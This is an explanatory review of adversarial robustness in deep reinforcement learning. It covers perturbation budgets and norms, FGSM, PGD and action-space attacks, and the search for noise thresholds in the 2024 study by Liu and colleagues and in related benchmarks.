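# Is there a perturbation size below which adversarial noise leaves a deep reinforcement learning policy unchanged?

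## The question and the terms it needs

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called a policy, by trial and error to make long sequences of decisions, such as which joints of a robot to push or which way to move a joystick. A policy that does its task well can still fail when someone adds a little noise to its input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) often cut the scores of Atari-playing policies by half or more with changes to the screen image so small that they disappear when the image is converted to 8-bit format.

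In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) asked, for five common training algorithms, whether there is an observable magnitude below which, or above which, perturbations do not affect the policy's behaviour. The upper threshold concerns saturation, where a policy already does so badly that more noise cannot hurt it. The lower threshold matters to anyone who knows how inaccurate their sensors are and wants to know whether they are accurate enough. Whether a lower threshold exists depends on what counts as behaviour. Noise can leave every command identical, or it can change the commands while the robot still covers the same ground, so a noise level may leave behaviour unchanged by one measure but not by the other.

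### A walking robot

The example will be *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot from Gymnasium, a standard library of test tasks. At each step the policy receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height of the torso in metres, seven angles in radians, two speeds in metres per second and seven rates of rotation. It then outputs an action, which consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The simulator applies the torques for 0.008 seconds, then computes the robot's new state and a reward. The reward is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques.

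An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the robot falls (its torso height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, or its torso leans by more than one radian) or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would have a return of about 1,000, and one that walked at 3.6 metres per second about 4,600. A robot that falls gets no reward for the remaining steps, so one mistake that causes a fall can reduce the return more than hundreds of slightly clumsy steps. Theoretical work usually gives later rewards less weight, while experiments tend to report the plain sum.

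The clean return is the return with no perturbation. It varies between episodes because Gymnasium starts each one from a slightly different pose, so experimenters average over many episodes.

Walker2D has continuous actions, so a torque can take any value in its range. An Atari game has discrete actions, a short list of joystick moves. A deep Q-network (DQN), the classic method for such games, scores each move and picks the one with the highest score. Its policy is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same action for the same input. A stochastic policy instead outputs a probability distribution, described for example by a mean torque and a spread, and draws the action from it at random. The difference between discrete and continuous actions matters for thresholds because small noise may leave a DQN's top move unchanged, while almost any change to the walking robot's input will shift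 some torque at least slightly.

### The adversary and its budget

The adversary is the person or process that chooses the noise. In an observation attack, it alters only the numbers that reach the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard formulation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, where the policy acts on a false reading but the physics continues from the true state. A robot may tip over because it corrects for a lean it does not have. In an action attack, the policy receives accurate readings and the adversary alters its output. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) writes the executed action as the chosen action plus δ, where no component of δ may exceed a limit ε.

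That limit is called the budget. It applies to each step separately, so an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can add a perturbation of up to 0.05 at each of the 1,000 steps in a full Walker2D episode.

The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any adversary within the budget can force on the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary as the one that causes this return. Experimenters normally can't compute that adversary for a neural network that controls a robot, so they run the best attacks they have. Apart from sampling error, the average return under any such attack is at or above the worst case. A high return under attack may therefore mean that the policy is robust or only that the attack is weak.

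A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning its list of changes into a single number. For the two-coordinate perturbation (0.03, −0.04), the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.04, and the l2 norm is the straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. A budget of 0.04 therefore allows this perturbation under l-infinity but not under l2. The gap widens with the number of coordinates. If all 17 of the robot's readings move by 0.05, the l-infinity size is 0.05, but the l2 size is about 0.21.

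This problem affects published comparisons. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests all its policies at budgets from 0 to 0.05, but measures them in l-infinity for discrete actions and in l2 for continuous ones. The same number is therefore a much tighter limit for the continuous-action policies. Huang and colleagues had avoided this mismatch by multiplying the l2 budget by the square root of the number of inputs. Their policies take 28,224 pixel values as input, so a nominal ε of 0.001 permits an l2 length of 0.168.

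Budgets also differ in their units. Zhang and colleagues apply theirs for simulated robots to normalised observations, which put the readings on a common scale. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, apply theirs to raw readings and note that this ties each budget to its environment. On raw readings, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 5 centimetres in the height of the torso and 0.05 radians per second in the rotation of a knee. Suppose that normalising divides each reading by its typical variation, using invented figures of 0.1 metres for height and 4 radians per second for knee rotation. The same ε then allows errors of 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians per second, which is ten times stricter for height and four times looser for knee rotation.

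Some experimenters express the perturbation budget as a percentage. If the clean values are (2.0, 0.1), a budget of 5% of each value permits changes of 0.1 and 0.005, and a reading of exactly zero cannot change. If the percentage is of the variable's whole range, the permitted change does not depend on the current value. Liu and colleagues use both conventions, and they warn against comparing these percentages with the ε values in their own gradient attacks.

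So an ε of 0.05 in one study is not equivalent to an ε of 0.05 in another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the customary budgets for three simulated robots: 0.05 for Walker2D, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests Walker2D at budgets of 1.0 and above, which is at least twenty times the customary figure but isn't evidence that the policy is twenty times as robust.

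Perturbation sizes may not be comparable even within one study. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* cautions that equal noise on observations and on actions need not be an equally strong change. Its example uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, whose size is given by a standard deviation. A standard deviation is not a budget either, since about one draw in three exceeds it.

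### How an attacker picks the noise

The crudest method is to add random noise. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) adds εu to a policy's actions, with each component of u drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and redrawn at every step. This noise stays within the budget but isn't chosen to harm the policy.

An attacker who can look inside the network can aim. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, starts from a loss L, a number that rises as the policy's output gets worse by some measure. Huang and colleagues choose a loss that rises as the policy's favourite action becomes less probable. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with each input, and FGSM moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises L:

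perturbed observation = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

Suppose the gradient of L with respect to two inputs is (0.8, −0.1) and ε is 0.05. FGSM adds (0.05, −0.05), which raises L by about 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.045. If L were exactly linear in the inputs, no perturbation within the l-infinity budget could raise it more. Random noise of the same size would not raise L on average.

Real networks bend, so the direction that is best at the start may not stay best. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

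next s = Π[current s + α · sign(∇L(current s))]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any coordinate more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. Mohan and colleagues take ten steps of ε/10 by default, so a coordinate that starts unperturbed reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Liu and colleagues take 25 steps because they saw no significant further damage beyond that.

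Both methods maximise a loss at the current time step, not the damage over an episode. Learned adversaries are networks trained to lower the victim's return over the whole episode.

A white-box attack has full access to the network's weights. A black-box attack has no access to the network's internals and relies on inputs and outputs, or on less, while gray-box attacks fall in between. The black-box label is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker trains its own policy on the same task, uses that policy's gradients to compute a perturbation, and applies it to the victim, often with considerable success. The black-box attacks of Liu and colleagues add noise by simple rules, such as shifting each value in the direction opposite to its sign.

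### What can stay unchanged

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to pose an attack on a network. An attacker can search for the smallest change to the input that alters the output, or for the change that has the largest effect within a fixed budget. Applied to a policy's choice of action, the first version gives each state an action margin, which is how far the observation must move before the chosen action changes. Repeating the second version at many budgets ε and measuring the return at each gives a return curve, which plots return against ε.

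The two do not measure the same thing, because "nothing changed" can refer to the actions, to the trajectory or to the average return.

A policy's actions are unchanged if, in every state, it outputs what it would have output without noise. For a stochastic policy, this means the same action probabilities, since the sampled actions can differ even without noise. Zhang and colleagues compare the action distributions with and without noise by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. For a DQN, this distance is 0 if the highest-valued action stays the same and 1 if it changes.

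The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions through the episode. Under an observation attack, identical actions give an identical trajectory if the starting pose and any random draws are also the same, because the attack does not change the physics. Under an action attack, the robot moves differently than it would have, even if the policy responds correctly to everything it receives. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack may need several steps to show its effect, which makes the attack harder to judge.

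Average return is the weakest of the three tests. It stays the same if the trajectories are identical, but it can also stay the same when they differ. The robot can place its feet differently and cover the same distance, or do worse in some episodes and make up for it in others. Return also leaves out anything the reward does not measure. Fan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attacks on observations made controllers violate safety limits without lowering task reward.

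### Three kinds of threshold

The exact threshold is the budget below which no allowed perturbation changes any action in the episode. For a deterministic policy under observation attack, it equals the smallest action margin among the states the policy passes through, so a single low-margin state in a thousand-step episode can determine it. If the actions are continuous torques, the threshold will usually be zero.

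A steady score under attack does not prove that a policy has a positive exact threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for the video game Pong that kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Their mathematical check could not guarantee that any of the policy's actions would stay the same at that budget. The actions may still have stayed the same, because this type of check can fail to certify an action that is safe.

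The tolerance threshold is the largest budget ε at which the worst-case return stays within a chosen margin of the clean return. Andam and colleagues write the margin as a fraction η of the clean return and train policies with η at 10%, 20% and 50%, holding ε fixed. To find a threshold, one instead fixes η and asks how large ε can grow. The question is well posed because a stronger adversary can always repeat what a weaker one did, so the worst-case return can never rise with the budget.

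The apparent threshold is the budget at which a particular experiment first detects an effect. *SafeExplorer* (2026) is a typical example, though it measures noise by standard deviation instead of a budget. It retrained HalfCheetah policies with Gaussian noise on the actions, using ten runs per noise level. The average return was 4,609 with no noise, 4,212 at a standard deviation of 0.05 and 2,813 at 0.10. The paper describes the first drop as within the variation between runs, which puts the apparent threshold at 0.10. But that drop is almost 9%, and ten runs that vary this much are too few to show whether it is real. Because the policies were retrained at each noise level, the results are also weak evidence of how one fixed policy would respond.

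A small invented example shows how much the three can differ. The robot has one reading, its lean, and two commands: "step" if the reading is zero or more, and "wait" if it is negative. An episode has 100 moments. The true lean is 0.2 at 99 of them and 0.01 at the other. Stepping is always right and earns a point, while waiting earns nothing. A mistake does not affect later moments, as it would on a real robot. Unrelated chance events move each episode's total up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

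- The exact threshold is 0.01, because any larger budget lets the adversary flip the one delicate decision.
- With a margin of 5%, the tolerance threshold is 0.2. Up to that budget the adversary can cost the robot one point in a hundred. Just beyond it, every decision can be flipped and the expected return is zero.
- An experimenter tries random noise at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with 50 episodes each. At the first three levels the noise costs less than half a point on average, which disappears in a sampling error of about 1.4 points. At 0.4 it costs about 25. The apparent threshold is 0.4, twice the budget at which a competent adversary could already take everything.

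The same gap appears on the real benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary policy on Walker2D, where its average return without perturbation was 4,620. At a budget of 0.05, the average return was 4,480 under random noise and 914 under their strongest attack.

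## The 2024 experiment that looked for a threshold

Liu and colleagues tested their threshold question on 25 pairings of a training algorithm with a simulated robot. They attacked the policies only after training had finished, so the policies could not learn to cope with the noise. They also asked whether attacks on observations do more harm than attacks on actions, and whether any common algorithm produces naturally robust policies. They presented an early version at a workshop in 2022 and published the full study in *AI Open* in 2024.

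### Five algorithms and five robots

Two of the algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), make successful actions more probable while limiting how much each update changes the policy. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a second network, called a Q-function, to estimate the return that follows an action, then moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) uses two Q-functions to reduce overestimation and adds noise to actions during training. SAC (soft actor-critic) also has two Q-functions, and its training objective includes a bonus for randomness in the choice of action.

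The five robots, all run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, were Walker2D, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer (a jointed chain that pushes itself through a fluid) and the four-legged Ant. Ant moves in three dimensions and the others only in a plane.

Each average covers 600 episodes, 100 for each of six random seeds. Liu and colleagues report the effect of an attack as ΔR%, the change in return as a percentage of the clean return. If an attack lowers the return from 4,600 to 2,300, ΔR% is −50.

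### Noise added by rule

Liu and colleagues built their black-box attacks from three choices. An attack adds noise either to the observation or to the action. The size of the noise is random, or a percentage of the variable's whole range, or a percentage of its current value. The direction then follows one of four rules:

- Push every variable further from zero, in the direction of its own sign.
- Push every variable against its own sign.
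- Draw one random direction at each step and apply it to all the variables.
- Draw a separate random direction for each variable at each step.

With a budget of 20% of the current value, a torque of 0.5 becomes 0.6 under the same-sign rule and 0.4 under the opposite-sign rule. Liu and colleagues compare such noise to extra friction or an added load on a real robot.

A percentage of the whole range is easy to interpret for torques, which run from −1 to 1, but harder for observations. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page lists the range of every observed variable as minus infinity to plus infinity, so 5% of the range is undefined until someone chooses finite limits. Liu and colleagues don't state the limits they used.

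The 2024 experiment began with perturbation budgets of 25, 50, 100 and 200%. Most of the change in return happened below 100%, so the researchers repeated the experiments in steps of 5%.

### Noise aimed with gradients

The experiment also included three white-box attacks. Two of them, FGSM and PGD, alter the observation to raise a loss. Liu and colleagues used the loss that had trained each policy network, so the attack differs between algorithms. For DDPG and TD3, the loss is the negative of the Q-function's estimate, so raising it pushes the policy towards actions with a low estimated return. PPO's loss compares new and old action probabilities, weighted by how well past actions turned out, so raising it harms performance less directly.

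For actions they used the Myopic Action Space attack, or MAS, from Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. At each step the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise R(s, a + δ) + (rewards of all later steps), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ b

where R is the reward, s the state, a the action the policy chose and b the budget. The attack is myopic because the calculation assumes that the policy will act undisturbed from the next step on, although the attacker will strike again then.

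An attacker usually can't differentiate the true reward, so Lee and colleagues substitute a proxy from the victim's networks. They use the Q-function if there is one, and otherwise the probability the policy gives to each action, on the assumption that probable actions are good. The attack computes the gradient of the proxy with respect to the action, moves the action in the direction that lowers the proxy, and shrinks the move if it exceeds the budget.

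Suppose a robot has two torques, (0.5, −0.2), and the gradient of the estimated return is (3, −4). A downhill step of size 0.1 gives a perturbation of (−0.3, 0.4), whose l2 length is 0.5. If the budget is 0.1, the attack scales the perturbation down to (−0.06, 0.08) and sends the torques (0.44, −0.12). To a first approximation, the estimated return falls by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

Lee and colleagues also built a look-ahead version, which simulates the next few steps and divides a total budget among them. They compared the two attacks on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The look-ahead attack had a total budget of 3 over five steps, and the myopic attack had 0.6 for each step. Over ten episodes, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return. So a budget at which the myopic attack appears harmless may not be safe against an attacker who plans ahead. The comparison isn't quite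 even, though, because the look-ahead attack could put more than 0.6 into a single step.

### How the return responded

On HalfCheetah, every rule-based attack lowered the average return of every algorithm at all four of the original budgets. The harm depended a good deal on the direction of the perturbation. Pushing variables against their own sign did the most harm and pushing them in the direction of their sign did the least, which held on every task except Ant. Choosing a separate random direction for each variable was slightly more harmful than using one shared direction.

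Raising the budget in 5% steps showed a difference between observation and action attacks. On HalfCheetah, observation attacks caused their largest drop in return between 0 and 10%, and further increases added progressively less. Action attacks had a small effect between 0 and 5%, which grew with the budget. At 25 and 50%, observation attacks were about as harmful as action attacks overall, and sometimes more so on Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2D. Beyond 50%, action attacks did more damage.

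The white-box attacks used a separate budget scale, taken from earlier literature, and their curves fell more steeply. Those curves also fluctuated on the way down, while the black-box averages fell steadily. The worst-case return cannot rise as the budget grows, so any rise in a curve suggests that the attack missed the worst case or that the average is noisy.

#### SAC and the other algorithms

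TD3 and SAC withstood the rule-based attacks best at every budget. DDPG did worst, mainly because of its results on Ant, and TRPO did worst when Ant was excluded. Liu and colleagues suspect that TD3 and SAC benefit from their paired Q-functions and the randomness in their training, but they did not test this. They could have done so by retraining TD3 without its action noise or with a single Q-function.

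SAC's advantage disappeared under MAS. Its return dropped sharply even at a small budget, while the other four algorithms performed much like one another. Leaving out Ant barely changed the result. The different budget scales can't explain SAC's fall in rank, because all five algorithms faced the same attack at the same budgets. The proxy might explain part of it. An attacker has to use the Q-function against DDPG and TD3, because their policies are deterministic and have no spread of action probabilities. PPO and TRPO have no Q-function, while SAC has both a Q-function and action probabilities. But access to a Q-function cannot be the whole reason, since DDPG and TD3 were much less fragile. Liu and colleagues call the result surprising and leave its cause open.

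DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to the white-box observation attacks. They are the only two of the algorithms whose training loss is a negative estimate of return, so the attacks may have worked better on them because raising that loss directly lowers the estimated return. The experiment cannot determine whether the policies were less robust or the attacks were more effective against these algorithms.

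#### Ant

On Ant, pushing the torques against their own sign raised the return for most algorithms, and pushing them along their sign was among the most damaging attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that Ant's more complex movement is responsible and that the trained policies were not optimal, which would leave room for a disturbance to improve them. Smaller torques also incur a smaller penalty in the reward, which may be another reason.

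Ant also has an outsized influence on averages of ΔR%, because ΔR% is the change in return as a percentage of the clean return. In benchmarks for Tianshou, a different training library from the one Liu and colleagues used, DDPG reached a return of about 990 on Ant and 11,719 on HalfCheetah. A loss of 1,000 points would be a ΔR% of −101 on Ant and −9 on HalfCheetah. If the policies in the 2024 study had similar returns, the same loss of points would affect the average about twelve times as much on Ant as on HalfCheetah.

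Liu and colleagues also mention that most of Ant's observed values are zero, which may be due to a software fault. A user reported in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, which concerns an older version of the task, that 84 of the 111 observed values were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0. If the study ran on that version, its value-scaled observation attacks left those zeros unchanged and could alter at most 27 inputs. Ant's results under those attacks would then be weak evidence about the other robots.

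### The sensitivity and robustness scores

Liu and colleagues condensed the black-box results into two scores for each algorithm. Robustness adds up ΔR% at budgets of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50% and averages the sum over attacks and tasks, so a value nearer zero is better. Sensitivity adds up the absolute changes between neighbouring budgets:

|ΔR₁₀ − ΔR₅| + |ΔR₁₅ − ΔR₁₀| + |ΔR₂₀ − ΔR₁₅| + |ΔR₂₅ − ΔR₂₀| + |ΔR₅₀ − ΔR₂₅|

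and averages that sum in the same way.

The sensitivity score leaves out whatever happens between budgets of 0 and 5%, which matters when looking for a threshold. If the return only ever falls as the budget grows, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum equals the drop between 5 and 50%. In an invented example, one policy loses 60% of its return at a budget of 5% and 65% at a budget of 50%, while a second loses 5% and 65%. Their sensitivities are 5 and 60, so the second policy scores as twelve times as sensitive even though it copes far better with small noise. The robustness score includes the loss at 5%, so it would rate the second policy as better here.

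For the white-box attacks, sensitivity is the sum of the pairwise differences between the results of MAS, FGSM and PGD. A low score therefore means that the three attacks did similar amounts of damage, whether small or large. For example, a policy that collapsed completely under all three would score zero.

These definitions may explain an apparent contradiction about TD3. Liu and colleagues rank it as the most robust algorithm across black-box and white-box attacks in their summary of results, but their conclusion lists it with DDPG as the most sensitive to white-box observation attacks. Both statements can be true because the ranking also includes MAS. The Ant results may also have contributed. At small budgets, MAS raised TD3's average ΔR% by almost 100%, and this anomaly disappeared when they excluded Ant.

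### The threshold in the conclusion

In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues write that observation attacks do more harm than action attacks "only until a certain threshold on the magnitude of the perturbation". Beyond it, the damage from observation attacks levels off, while the damage from action attacks may keep growing. On the coarse grid, the threshold is at a budget of about 50%.

This threshold is the point where two return curves cross. Noise below it still does a lot of harm. On HalfCheetah, the observation attacks had already caused their steepest losses by the time the noise reached 10%, so 50% is not a safe level of sensor error.

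The crossing is only partly an upper threshold, or saturation point. Observation attacks nearly saturate, but the evidence for action attacks is mixed. On the coarse grid, Liu and colleagues saw even the weakest attacks saturate above 100%. In the average over all tasks, however, action attacks kept lowering the return at a roughly constant rate up to 200%. Much of that continued decline came from the Ant task. Without Ant, the return fell more slowly, though still faster than under observation attacks.

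The closest result to a lower threshold is on HalfCheetah, where action attacks between 0 and 5% had a small effect. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as small, not absent. The result doesn't give a tolerance threshold, because they set no margin below which a loss would count as no change. It doesn't give an exact threshold either, because they recorded returns and did not compare the policy's actions with and without noise.

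### Why observation attacks might level off

The attack that pushes each observed value against its own sign, by a percentage of that value, has a simple formula. It multiplies the whole observation by 1 − ε. The same-sign attack multiplies it by 1 + ε. For a walking robot whose torso is 1.2 metres above the ground, the policy receives these heights:

| Budget | Opposite-sign attack | Height received | Same-sign attack | Height received |
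|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × observation | 1.14 m | 1.05 × observation | 1.26 m |
| 50% | 0.5 × observation | 0.60 m | 1.5 × observation | 1.80 m |
| 100% | zero | 0 m | 2 × observation | 2.40 m |
| 200% | −1 × observation | −1.20 m | 3 × observation | 3.60 m |

At 100%, the opposite-sign attack replaces every reading with zero, so the policy receives the same input at every step and, if it is deterministic, outputs the same torques. At 200%, the input varies again but with every sign reversed, so a robot leaning forward appears to be leaning back. There is no general reason to expect a lower return from reversed readings than from zeros, so it would not be surprising if the attack did little extra damage between 100% and 200%.

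That is an inference from the formula, and it explains only part of the levelling off. The effect of observation attacks was already levelling off well below 100%, where the readings still contain information. The inference also doesn't apply to the same-sign attack, which never erases the input.

Two other explanations account for more, though they are also inferences. One is that even moderate budgets produce readings that never occurred in training. With the torso at 1.2 metres, the opposite-sign attack pushes the height reading below 0.8 metres, Walker2D's limit for a fall, once the budget exceeds one third. The policy was not trained to walk at such a height, so further distortion may not make its response much worse.

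The other explanation is that a failed policy has little return left to lose. Gymnasium ends a Hopper episode once the robot has fallen, so an attack that topples it at the start leaves a return near zero, and a stronger attack can hardly lower it further. HalfCheetah never ends an episode early, but a motionless robot gets no reward for speed and loses at most 0.6 points per step for its torques, so its return over 1,000 steps is between −600 and 0. For a policy with a clean return of 11,719, ΔR% would be between about −105 and −100. An attack would have to make the robot run backwards to lower the return much further, and noise added by a simple rule is unlikely to do that.

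One could test the blindness explanation by feeding each policy zeros for a whole episode and comparing the return with the level where the observation curves flatten. Liu and colleagues did not include this comparison.

Action attacks can also lower the return by increasing the penalty for large torques. According to Gymnasium's *Ant* page, the reward function subtracts 0.5 times the sum of the robot's squared torques at every step. If all eight torques are normally 0.5, the penalty is 1 point per step. A same-sign attack that raises them all to the limit of 1 increases it to 4 points. If the robot stays upright for all 1,000 steps, this lowers the return by 3,000 points, three times the clean return of the Tianshou DDPG policy, before counting any loss of speed. HalfCheetah has six torques and a penalty weight of 0.1, so the same change lowers the return by 450 points, or about 4% of Tianshou's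 clean return on that task. Gymnasium sets Hopper's weight at only 0.001. A decline that continues to 200% on Ant may therefore reflect the torque penalty more than any further loss of control.

### What the experiment could not detect

The smallest nonzero rule-based budget was 5%, which for a torso height of 1.2 metres is an error of 6 centimetres. That is large for a position sensor. The observation attacks did their greatest damage on HalfCheetah between 0 and 10%, so a tolerance threshold for those attacks could easily lie below the smallest budget tested. The data would look the same whether the return stayed level up to 4% and then fell, or declined as soon as any noise was added.

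The small effect of action attacks below 5% is just as ambiguous. Suppose the loss in return grows with the square of the budget and reaches 40% at a budget of 50%. At a budget of 5%, the loss would be 0.4%, too small to notice on a chart that also shows the 40% loss. The curve would look flat near zero even though every increase in the budget lowered the return.

Averaging over tasks can hide a threshold. Suppose five robots lose nothing up to budgets of 3, 8, 13, 18 and 23% respectively, and lose 80% of their return above those budgets. Their average loss at budgets of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% is then 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80%, which is a straight line even though every robot has a sharp threshold. Liu and colleagues avoid this particular problem in an appendix with separate charts for each task, but their curves of ΔR% against budget combine all five tasks or all except Ant.

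The rules that generate the black-box noise also use no information about how the policy works, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that black-box attacks can be much more sophisticated. A policy that tolerates a 5% push against the sign of every reading may still fail when an attacker combines smaller errors in the right directions. FGSM, PGD and MAS search for those directions, but only one time step at a time. A learned adversary might lower the return at budgets where every attack in the study appears harmless, for example by putting the robot off balance over several strides and then preventing it from recovering.

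## Return curves measured on other agents and tasks

Other experimenters have tried finer budgets than those of the 2024 experiment, on video games, driving tasks and camera-guided robots. Some of their return curves start falling at the first budget tested. Others stay level and then drop, stay level throughout, or rise before they fall.

### Atari games

Huang and colleagues ran one of the first experiments of this kind in 2017, using four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). A3C, or asynchronous advantage actor-critic, trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is. They trained five policies for each game and algorithm pair and kept up to three of the best. They then attacked these policies with FGSM at several perturbation budgets, averaging the return over ten episodes for each point on the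 curve.

Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases an l-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the policy's return by half or more. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable. This budget is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. If the clean pixels sit on whole grey levels, rounding the input after the attack would undo any change smaller than half a level, giving the policy an exact threshold of about 0.002.

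The same nominal budget did the most damage under the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. Huang and colleagues multiplied the l1 budget by the number of inputs, so an ε of 0.001 allowed a total change of 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong example, the best l1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested budgets from 0 to 0.01 on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They trained the policies with DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C), and each point on their curves averages ten games. Besides FGSM, they used fixed perturbations, computed in advance so that an attacker can add them to the game in real time.

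The best of these fixed perturbations more than halved the return in every pairing at budgets of 0.004 and above. At 0.01, all the aimed attacks destroyed the policy's performance in every pairing except PPO on Freeway. Random noise caused no significant drop at any budget in the range.

The same researchers attacked PPO policies for Walker2D and for Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot, at budgets from 0 to 0.2 with 50 episodes per point, and concluded that their attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. The policies came from the 2020 study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose strongest attack had ruined an ordinary Walker2D policy at 0.05, so the 0.2 figure probably reflects weak attacks. Tekgul and colleagues give a likely reason for the weakness, which is that their perturbations lower the network's estimate of how good its situation is without necessarily making the policy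 choose worse torques.

### A level start followed by a collapse

Robust training can change the shape of the curve. Tekgul and colleagues downloaded DQN policies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained to keep their output steady under small perturbations. They ran five attacks on these policies and on their own ordinary ones, averaging scores over ten games. The table gives the lowest and highest average score across the five attacks. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a Freeway score is the number of successful crossings.

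| Game and training | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary | 21 | −21.0 to −19.8 | −21.0 to −19.9 | −21.0 to −20.0 |
| Pong, robust | 21 | 21 | −21.0 to −14.6 | −21.0 to −20.6 |
| Freeway, ordinary | 34 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 0.0 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.2 |
| Freeway, robust | 30 | 30 | 29.4 to 30.0 | 20.9 to 21.1 |

The robust Pong policy won every game with a perfect score at a budget of 0.01 and lost heavily at 0.02. For these five attacks, the tolerance threshold therefore lies between those two budgets for any sensible margin. A stronger attack might still succeed at 0.01, so the results show only that the true threshold is below 0.02.

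On Freeway the decline was gentler. The robust policy lost at most 2% of its clean score at a perturbation size of 0.02 and about 30% at 0.05, but it made fewer crossings than the ordinary policy without an attack.

With a defence in place, the return can also partly recover as the noise grows. Tekgul and colleagues tested Visual Foresight, which predicts each screen from earlier ones. If the agent's assessments of the real and predicted screens differ too much, the defence uses the action that suits the predicted screen. Against one of the fixed perturbations, the average Pong score was 0.7 at a budget of 0.01, 9.4 at 0.02 and 7.6 at 0.05. Larger perturbations may be easier to detect. A test at 0.02 alone would have missed the greater harm at 0.01.

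### LunarLander and Highway

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC for *RoAd-RL*, published in June 2026, on LunarLander, which has eight observed numbers, and Highway, a driving task with 25. They attacked with FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. JSMA alters only the readings that most influence the output, by default two at a time. Each point averages 120 episodes, 40 for each of three random seeds.

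They condensed each return curve into a normalised area, which is the area under the attacked curve divided by the area under a flat line at the clean return. A score of 1 means no loss on average, but the score does not reveal at which budget a loss began. Without any defence, the scores were:

| Task and algorithm | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
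| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On LunarLander, DQN lost the most return under FGSM and SAC lost the most under PGD. PPO's scores above 1 come from a weak policy. Its best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5, against 273.4 for DQN, and Mohan and colleagues describe it as near a random baseline. Small perturbations sometimes improved its return, and larger ones eventually made it collapse. The improvements would count as no change under a tolerance threshold based only on losses, even though the policy must have been acting differently.

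#### The flat line on Highway

PPO's score of 1.000 on Highway could mean that the policy tolerates noise or that it barely uses its input. Mohan and colleagues set each episode's random seed with a fixed formula, so attacked and clean runs can start from the same traffic. Identical actions would then give identical returns and a score of exactly 1. The score therefore suggests that the attacks changed few actions or none.

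The defences in the same benchmark may help explain this result. Each alters the observation before the policy receives it. One rounds every reading to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values, and another replaces suspicious observations with older ones. PPO scored 1.000 with all six defences under all three attacks, but replacing suspicious observations with older ones cut SAC's score on Highway to between 0.15 and 0.17.

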